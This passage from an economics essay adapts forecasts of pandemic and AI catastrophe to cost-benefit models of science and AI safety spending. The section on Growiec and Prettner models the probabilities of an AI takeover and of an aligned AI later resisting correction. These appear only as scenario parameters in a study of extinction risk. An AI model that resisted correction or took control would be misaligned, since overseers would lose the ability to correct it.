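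Clancy assumes that a transformed world has no engineered pandemics and divides each forecast by the probability that no transformation happens. This raises the experts' forecast from 10.25% to 14.6% and the superforecasters' from 4% to 4.16%. It overcorrects a little, since a pandemic could also happen before the transformation.

Clancy next uses the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 to find yearly rates. For experts, the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity starts at 0.18% a year and rises to 0.58% in 2037. For superforecasters, it rises from 0.04% to 0.08% in 2038. Clancy chose the years in which the rates rise. Later years would imply larger increases, because the extra risk forecasters expected by 2050 would be spread over less time.

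The experts' forecasts imply that the rate falls back to 0.13% after 2050, but Clancy keeps it at 0.58%. This gives about a one in three chance of such a pandemic by 2100, more than twice the 14.6% in the experts' forecasts. Clancy deliberately errs towards overstating the danger so that a result in favour of science will be more convincing. The overstatement mainly affects the mildest pandemics, since the rates for catastrophe and extinction are fitted separately to the forecasts for 2100.

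Finally, Clancy sorts pandemics into bands, assumes an average death toll for each and adds up the results. The table reproduces the sum using the experts' forecasts.

| Share of humanity killed | Assumed average | Yearly probability before 2037 | Yearly probability from 2037 | Yearly mortality from 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 2% | 0.16% | 0.49% | 0.0098% |
| 10% to 100% | 20% | 0.0216% | 0.0669% | 0.0134% |
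| Extinction | 100% | 0% | 0.0228% | 0.0228% |
| **Total** | | | | **0.0460%** |

The same sum for the years before 2037 gives 0.0075%, so the experts' value of d, the yearly mortality added by the time of perils, is 0.0385 percentage points. For superforecasters, yearly mortality rises from 0.0020% to 0.0041%, so d is 0.0021 percentage points. Clancy compares these figures with Covid-19, which killed about 0.1% of humanity in 2021. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to an extra year of Covid-19 at its 2021 level every 48 years, and the experts' figure to one every two and a half years.

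Extinction accounts for half of the experts' total of 0.0460%, but only about 4% of the superforecasters' total. The assumed averages therefore matter proportionally more for the superforecasters.

### How much the assumed death tolls matter

Clancy presents the averages of 2% and 20% as a preference and gives no evidence for them. If losses between the 10% threshold and extinction followed a power law, the average loss in that band would be 19% for superforecasters, very close to Clancy's 20%, but 30% for experts. The next table shows the results if the average in that band is higher.

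| Average killed in the 10% to 100% band | Superforecasters, total | Superforecasters, added (d) | Experts, total | Experts, added (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0041% | 0.0021% | 0.046% | 0.039% |
| 50% | 0.008% | 0.004% | 0.066% | 0.052% |
| Almost 100% | 0.014% | 0.007% | 0.099% | 0.075% |

The value of d rises less than the total because a higher average also raises mortality before the time of perils. Every d in the table is below the break-even values of 0.13% and 0.15%. Even if pandemics in both bands killed the maximum for their band, the experts' d would be only 0.10%. So if only the deaths matter, and not the loss of future generations, no tail shape above the 1% threshold makes the pause worthwhile.

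Clancy counts pandemics that kill less than 1% of humanity as killing nobody. But the additional small pandemics would have to kill about 0.09% of humanity every year, nearly as many people as Covid-19 killed in 2021, to raise the experts' d from 0.0385% to 0.13%.

The assumed average loss affects how valuable science looks, but the choice of forecasters matters more. In Clancy's preferred version, with the experts' forecasts, a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving $48 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Raising the average loss from 20% to 50% lowers that figure to about $41. Using the superforecasters' forecasts instead of the experts' raises it from $48 to $68.

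### Testing a single power law

If one power law described the whole range, the tail exponent α would be the same between 1% and 10% as between 10% and 100%. The superforecasters' exponent between 1% and 10% is log10(4/0.85) = 0.67.

| Forecasts | α from 1% to 10% | α from 10% to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.67 | 1.93 |
| Experts, with Clancy's 4% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Experts, with Williams's 3% | 0.53 | 0.48 |

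A single power law clearly does not fit the superforecasters' forecasts. Extending the line through their first two forecasts gives a 0.18% chance of extinction, 18 times their own estimate. Adding a point mass at extinction would not fix this, because their estimate is already lower than the power law predicts. They seem to think that as a pandemic killed more people, the remaining survivors would become harder to kill.

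For the experts, the same extrapolation predicts 1.6%, compared with their forecast of 1%. The fit is closer with the 3% median that Williams reports, which gives a prediction of 0.9%. With only seven experts, the test is weak evidence of how biosecurity experts in general estimate tail probabilities.

The superforecasters' steep tail partly reflects a change during the tournament. In the first survey, their medians were 1.3% for catastrophe and 0.1% for extinction, a ratio of 8% and an exponent of 1.1. By the final survey, the ratio had fallen to 1.2%. Williams found that extinction forecasts also fell about tenfold among superforecasters who answered both surveys, so dropouts don't explain the change. The organisers didn't ask for written reasons, so it is hard to tell whether participants had learned something about pathogens or had just become more comfortable with very small numbers.

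Both groups gave much lower extinction ratios for natural pathogens. The medians in Williams imply 0.2% for superforecasters and 1.2% for experts. The curves fitted to 72 historical epidemics imply 11% to 45% when extended to extinction, so either the forecasters are far too optimistic about natural pandemics or those curves don't hold at the extreme. The experts' ratio is more than 20 times as high for engineered pathogens as for natural ones. Applying the tail from past epidemics to engineered ones would mean assuming that deliberate design doesn't change its shape.

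A newer survey gives a probability for a fourth threshold, but combining it with the tournament's forecasts gives an implausible result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median chance of 0.3% that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The tournament's experts gave a yearly chance of 0.18%, before the time of perils, for an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. Together, the two figures imply an α of only 0.08, which would make a pandemic 800 times as deadly just 40% less likely. It is more plausible that the two surveys recruited people with different levels of concern.

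### What extinction adds

The break-even values of 0.13% and 0.15% account for the death of everyone alive at the time of extinction but not for the loss of humanity's potential future, which Clancy adds separately. Let V be the value of the whole future after the world leaves its present course, measured in years of today's global welfare. If bringing the time of perils forward by a year adds a probability e of extinction, the expected loss is approximately e × V.

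| Clancy's preferred version | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of extinction (e) | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Net benefit of a year of science, in years of today's global welfare | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The net benefit is small, about 8 to 11 days of global welfare, because most of it arrives decades from now and Clancy discounts it. Dividing the benefit by e gives approximately the last row. In the first version of the model, the thresholds are higher, at 91,000 and 472 years, but the gap between the groups is about as large.

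Anyone who uses the experts' forecasts and thinks humanity probably has more than a century of prosperity ahead should prefer the pause. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future must be worth thousands of years of today's welfare for the pause to look better. The shape of the tail matters far less than the choice of forecasters. Raising the average loss in the middle band from 20% to 50% lowers the experts' threshold from 95 years to about 80, while switching to the superforecasters raises it 200-fold.

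Faster science could also make the time of perils safer. Clancy expects this period to last about 50 years, so starting it a year earlier adds about 2% to humanity's exposure. Science would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to cancel that out, but a year of science typically cuts ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%.

Clancy puts a 75% probability on the superforecasters being right, for three reasons. Participants who better predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. Participants who worried most about AI also gave higher probabilities to asteroids and supervolcanoes, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. And in an earlier study, experts' estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks over ten years, but only one occurred.

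None of these is strong. The scoring may penalise views just for being unusual. General pessimism could explain some of the gap between the groups, but that doesn't show how much to correct for it. If attacks happen independently and the correct expected number is 2.75, there will still be one or none about a quarter of the time. Since the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views, the 75% is mostly a personal judgment.

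Even if the experts are right, Clancy estimates a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, in which case slowing science can't delay the danger, and a separate 50% chance that faster science would reduce the overall risk by producing defences sooner. The chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction is therefore 25% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%. Clancy concludes that policymakers should speed up science and reduce biological risks as separate goals.

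However, as Clancy acknowledges, even a 6% probability could favor the pause if the possible loss is large enough. Clancy declines to multiply the probability by the loss because of a distrust of models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. As a rough estimate, multiplying 6% by the experts' 0.0229% gives an extinction probability of 0.0014%. If faster science has no effect on extinction in the other 94% of cases, the pause is better when the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of today's welfare. People who expect humanity to last for many millennia could accept all of Clancy's probabilities and still reject the conclusion.

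The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey gives more reason to think that slowing science would come too late. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. If AI is what gives small groups the ability to make dangerous viruses, the time of perils may start well before 2037, and a pause in academic biology would do little to delay it.

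### Which steps carry over to AI

An economist could use the same bands for AI, except the mildest, because the AI forecasts have no 1% threshold. Each band would have an average loss, and the value of the future would be a separate term.

Clancy's first adjustment doesn't work for AI. It removes the cases in which AI transforms the world before 2100, on the assumption that engineered pandemics then stop being a threat, but most of the danger from AI lies in those cases. An economist would instead need the probability of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives. The LEAP survey's forecasts for rapid progress come closer to this.

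A constant yearly rate also fits AI risk less well than pandemic risk. Pandemics can happen repeatedly, and Clancy's dangerous period lasts for decades, whereas an AI takeover would happen at most once and might be possible only during a short transition. A constant rate would also hide the rise in the AI extinction ratio between 2030 and 2100.

The average loss in the middle band could matter more for AI than for pathogens. The AI experts' forecasts of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction convert to constant yearly rates of about 0.16% and 0.04%. Yearly mortality is then 0.06% if catastrophes in that band kill 20% of humanity on average, 0.10% if they kill 50%, and close to 0.16% if they kill almost everyone. Clancy's break-even values of 0.13% and 0.15% fall inside that range, whereas mortality from pathogens stayed below them under every tail shape. But those values are based on the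 historical benefits of science, and AI would need its own break-even values. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, people might accept a much higher risk of death.

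## What different economic models take from the distribution

None of the economic models of AI discussed here, including the April 2026 version of Growiec and Prettner's, takes probabilities for several death tolls as an input. Clancy's pandemic model comes closest. Economists can still adapt the AI models, because each needs only one or two features of the severity distribution. For the AI experts' forecasts for 2100, expected mortality is 5.7% if losses follow a power law, but it could be anywhere from 3.9% to 12%. This range hardly affects the results of some models, but in others the value within it determines whether AI should be developed at all.

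### Expected mortality in a model of safety spending

In Jones's 2025 model, a society divides its income between consumption and AI safety for ten years. At the end, AI either kills everyone or harms nobody. People should keep adding to safety spending until the last dollar buys no more than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones reduces this condition to a short formula:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

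Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life, the result is 1.8%.

The full calibration is less cautious and assumes a 1% probability of extinction if society spends nothing. It also assumes that no amount of money can remove more than half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The value of a life falls from $10 million to $7.5 million by the time the risk materializes, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will then have 30. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

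The best level of spending rises less than proportionally with the risk. Doubling the risk to 2% raises it to 23.2% of GDP, and halving the risk to 0.5% lowers it to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameters, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. With the other parameters at their baseline values, spending nothing is best if the risk is below about 0.24%.

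Partial catastrophes are easy to add to the model if people care only about their own survival. Suppose there are N people and each death costs v dollars. A disaster that kills a share x of them costs x × N × v, so the expected cost is N × v × expected mortality. An economist can therefore replace the extinction risk with expected mortality, as long as the survivors are otherwise unharmed.

At $10 million per life, expected mortality of 3.9%, 5.7% and 12% corresponds to losses of $390,000, $570,000 and $1.2 million per person before discounting. The largest is about 14 years of US GDP per person, which few people could pay. These figures illustrate how the loss grows with expected mortality, but they don't estimate what people would give up to avoid it.

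*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), a work on medical diagnosis, offers some evidence on where the straight line ends. It reports what one expert would pay to avoid risks of death between 0.1% and 5%. His answers stayed within a factor of two of a constant $20 million per life, but the work stresses that the relationship holds only for small probabilities. A risk of 12% is more than twice the largest he considered.

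The line may also fail for very small risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on fears that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, values the loss of humanity at $30 quadrillion, or $5 million for each of six billion people. It considers the legal scholar Richard Posner's conjecture that people might demand no compensation for a minuscule risk, but rejects any adjustment for this because a life doesn't lose value when the threat to it is improbable. Both could be right, since Posner's conjecture is about how people would price such a risk and the article's argument is about how they should.

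Jones's model handles large risks better than simple multiplication, because people in it can't spend more than their income and value consumption more as it becomes scarce. The next table shows new solutions of the model that use the tournament's forecasts, with every other parameter at its baseline value. The forecasts match the model's risk only loosely, since they run to 2100 and the model's risk arrives after ten years.

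| Assumption about partial catastrophes | AI experts: mortality risk | AI experts: best spending, share of GDP | Superforecasters: mortality risk | Superforecasters: best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3% | 27% | 0.38% | 5% |
| Each kills a tenth of humanity | 3.9% | 30% | 0.56% | 9% |
| Power law | 5.7% | 34% | 0.88% | 14% |
| Each kills almost everyone | 12% | 41% | 2.13% | 24% |

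With the experts' forecasts, expected mortality triples from the mildest partial catastrophes to the deadliest, but spending rises by only a little over a third. Society already spends 30% of its income in the mildest case, so further sacrifices hurt more and little of the removable risk is left. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the same change multiplies spending by two and a half. The shape of the tail therefore matters most to an economist who trusts the superforecasters' lower forecasts.

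### When expected mortality decides whether to build AI

Jones's growth model concerns an earlier decision, whether to use advanced AI at all. The figures below are from the 2023 working paper. Jones published a version of it as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In the simpler form of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so a 1% yearly risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain. A 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so society should stop immediately. The break-even risk is 10/6, or about 1.7% a year.

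As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and eventually even a 1% risk is too high. How soon depends on risk aversion (γ), which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

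Partial catastrophes can change this decision. Suppose the yearly extinction risk is 1% and partial catastrophes are as common relative to extinction as in the AI experts' forecasts. If each kills a tenth of humanity, the yearly risk of death is 1.3%, and with γ = 1 society should use AI for about 17 years. If losses instead follow a power law, the risk is 1.9%, which is above the break-even point, so society should not start using AI.

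The richer form of the model has a one-time risk and allows AI to improve medicine. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk that Jones's social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximizes everyone's total well-being, would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
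|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ = 2 and no medical benefits, the highest expected mortality the planner would accept is 4.9%, which falls inside the range implied by the experts' forecasts. The planner would develop AI if every partial catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity (3.9%), but not if losses followed a power law (5.7%). An economist who counted only the 3% chance of extinction would also develop AI, which would be a mistake if losses followed the power law.

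With 10% growth, the tail shape doesn't affect the planner's decision for the other two values of γ. The planner accepts the risk if γ is close to 1 and rejects it if γ = 3. If AI halves the ordinary death rate, the planner accepts even a 12% risk at all three values, because longer lives offset deaths directly, whereas extra consumption soon loses its value when γ is above 1.

### Objections to adding up deaths

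All these calculations treat a disaster that is certain to kill 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones points out that many people's instincts differ, and that respecting those instincts could lower the limits on acceptable extinction risk.

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) discusses the opposite possibility, that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier's evidence is US spending on preventing asteroid impacts. She puts the yearly chance of an impact fatal to the country, or to a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that about $3 billion of spending halved this risk. Over ten years, that prevents about 4,000 expected American deaths at about $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5 million.

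The gap does not necessarily mean that people place a low value on preventing extinction. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA. She suggests that voters may be unable to judge whether spending is adequate when probabilities are so small, and that countries may wait for others to pay.

Her estimate also depends on an assumption about severity. About two fifths of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but the calculation assumes that one of these hitting the United States would kill all 340 million Americans. A city is a small part of the country, and leaving these impacts out raises the implied value of a life to about $1.2 million. The rest of the risk comes from asteroids that could cause "possible collapse of civilization". If such an impact killed half of all Americans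 instead of all of them, the implied value would be about $2.5 million, a third of Jones's figure.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. The question appears in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides dated 2023 although it responds to Jones's 2025 paper. Lashkari also lists catastrophes that might kill nobody and so would add nothing to expected mortality, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of political power.

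Lashkari also suggests that people who dislike not knowing a probability may want the policy that does best under the least favourable probability they consider possible. This would settle the choice of tail shape for safety spending, because an economist would always enter 12%, the top of the range from the experts' forecasts. The best spending in Jones's model would then be 41% of GDP. For comparison, Lashkari puts current US spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. The rule is simple, but it gives no weight to evidence that partial catastrophes would be milder.

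### Extinction and the value of the future

If extinction also destroys a future worth k times the lives of everyone alive today, the total expected loss is

expected mortality + k × 3%,

measured as a percentage of the value of all present lives. The next table shows this total for the experts' forecasts.

| Value of the future (k) | Each partial catastrophe kills a tenth | Power law | Each kills almost everyone | Highest total divided by lowest |
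|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 12% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 8.7% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 9.9% | 11.7% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 33.9% | 35.7% | 42% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 304% | 306% | 312% | 1.03 |

The gap between the lowest and highest totals is always 8.1 points, but it shrinks relative to the total as k grows. At k = 0, the tail shape changes the total by a factor of three, and at k = 10, by about a quarter.

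The probability of extinction matters more as k grows. If the extinction ratio is 7%, as in Metaculus's indirect estimate, instead of 25%, the probability of extinction is 0.84% and expected mortality under the power law is 3.5%. Raising the ratio from 7% to 25% multiplies the total by 1.6 at k = 0, but triples it at k = 10, from 11.9% to 35.7%. An economist who values the future highly would therefore learn more from a better forecast of extinction than from forecasts at new thresholds between 10% and 100%.

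The discount rate largely determines k. Suppose the people alive today have 40 years left, and a population of the same size replaces them forever. Then k is about 0.2 at a discount rate of 5% a year, 2 at 1%, and 12 at 0.2%. Growiec and Prettner use rates across this whole range. Jones's case with one future generation corresponds to k = 2.

If people care less about extinction than about separate deaths, as Chevalier thinks possible, k is negative. At k = −0.5, extinction is half as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and the totals run from 2.4% to 10.5%, so the shape matters even more than at k = 0.

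The formula assumes that humanity recovers from every partial catastrophe. If it never recovered from a tenth of them, there would be a further 0.9% chance of losing the future. At k = 10, that adds nine points to the total, slightly more than the gap between the lowest and highest totals. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the deeper difficulty that survival, civilization's capacity and people's control over their lives need not share a scale, whereas using a single k assumes they do.

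A large k also affects which safety measures are worth buying. Under the power law, partial catastrophes contribute 2.7 points to expected mortality and extinction contributes 3. Halving the probability of partial catastrophes saves 1.35 points whatever the value of k, while halving the probability of extinction saves 1.5 points at k = 0 and 16.5 at k = 10. Jones assumes that spending reduces the whole risk by the same share, so a version with several death tolls would need a separate estimate of that share for each.

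### Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities

Growiec and Prettner need more than the probability of extinction. If p₁ to p₄ are their probabilities of AI's arrival, a takeover, conflicting goals and, for an AI that starts out aligned, later resistance to correction, the formula is

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

Forecasts of extinction can't determine four unknowns. The table shows some of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative values. The final column is calculated and covers "cornucopia", a takeover by an AI that stays aligned and makes humanity enormously rich.

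| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.6% |

The top two rows have similar probabilities of doom, but cornucopia is ten times as likely in one as in the other. A severity distribution describes only losses, so even a perfect one would not give the probability of cornucopia. Researchers would have to ask forecasters for the four probabilities separately.

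The acceptable risk also depends on when extinction would happen. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, a benevolent planner would accept a takeover only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. If the AI turned dangerous only after 50 years, the limit on p₄ would be about 1.2%, because people would enjoy decades of rapid growth first. If extinction were certain, the planner would accept a takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later.

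The 0.28% limit isn't directly comparable to the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the limit applies once a takeover has happened, whereas their figure also covers futures without one. In the bottom row of the table, a takeover has a 2% probability, and the risk of immediate doom after it is 10%. That is about 36 times the limit, so no assumption about partial catastrophes could justify the project.

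The limit depends much more on how Growiec and Prettner value life. They count death as zero well-being and assume that consumption never falls below a subsistence level, at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's growth model. If their calculation used Jones's value and nothing else changed, the planner would accept a risk of about 16%. That is above the whole range of expected mortality from the experts' forecasts, though the forecasts are not conditional on a takeover either.

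Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much society would pay to remove the risk of extinction. They use γ = 1 because at higher values society would give up almost everything. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would sacrifice 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. Jones's figure of 15.8% is lower partly because Jones assumes a risk of only 1%, and partly because even unlimited spending can't eliminate the risk in that model.

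### The extreme tail

Some economists worry that the worst outcomes could dominate any calculation, however improbable they are. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed how this can happen with a result he called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman considers people who have to estimate, from a limited number of observations, how widely future consumption could vary. If they knew the spread exactly and the logarithm of consumption followed a bell curve, extreme falls would be too improbable to matter much. But they have to allow for the true spread being much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a distribution whose tail follows a power law.

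Each extra dollar becomes more valuable as consumption falls. With γ = 2, a tenfold fall makes a dollar 100 times as valuable, and a hundredfold fall makes it 10,000 times as valuable. Suppose the tail exponent is 4, so that doubling the size of the fall on a log scale divides its probability by 16. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold fall then divides the probability by 16 but multiplies the value of a dollar by 100. The next doubling, to a ten-thousandfold fall, divides the probability by 16 again but multiplies the value by 10,000. The product of probability and value keeps growing, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite, and people would give up any amount of consumption today to guarantee one extra dollar of it in the future.

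The result requires that consumption can come arbitrarily close to zero, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as it does, and that the tail is heavy enough. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that a heavy tail alone is not enough. If the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^b, expected well-being is finite when b + 2 > γ. For example, it is finite for b = 1.5 and γ = 2.5, but infinite for b = 1 and γ = 3.5.

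Nordhaus also finds the assumption about near-zero consumption unrealistic, because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, which suggests they place a very large but finite value on avoiding disaster.

If each life has a finite value, deaths from AI can't produce Weitzman's infinity. A power law with an exponent of 0.60 and no upper limit would have an infinite average, but severity can't exceed 1, so with the experts' forecasts the expected loss is at most 12% of the value of all present lives. Nordhaus calls this kind of case "weak tail dominance", in which the tail strongly affects the result but the result is still finite.

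The expected loss can also be infinite because of future generations. If an economist gives them full weight and expects them to continue forever, k is infinite, and so is the expected loss for any probability of extinction above zero. The result is the same whatever the shape of the tail, and whether the probability is the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%.

Weitzman's problem could reappear in a model of AI through the consumption of survivors. In Jones's growth model with γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Well-being is 6 at today's consumption, zero (the same as death) at a seventh of it, and −93 at a hundredth. In this model, falling to a hundredth of today's consumption is therefore 16.5 times as bad as dying, a loss of 99 rather than 6.

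Suppose partial catastrophes kill 30% of humanity on average, as under the power law, and one in ten permanently reduces the survivors to a hundredth of today's consumption. With a 9% probability of a partial catastrophe, the average person then has a 0.63% chance of surviving in extreme poverty. If the economist counts that outcome as 16.5 times as bad as death, it is equivalent to an additional 10.4 points of expected mortality, more than all the deaths together. If the economist assumes instead that no life can be worse than death, surviving in poverty adds only 0.63 points.

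Weitzman uses a similar floor to avoid the infinity. He sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and derives it from the value of a statistical life. With γ = 2, the floor is about a hundredth of today's consumption if a life is worth 100 times annual consumption, and about a thousandth if it is worth 1,000 times. Weitzman warns that the answer can still be enormous and depends on a number nobody knows well. Such choices already differ widely among the models of AI. Life is no better than death at a seventh of today's consumption in Jones's growth model, and at about 1/47,000 of it in Growiec and Prettner's.
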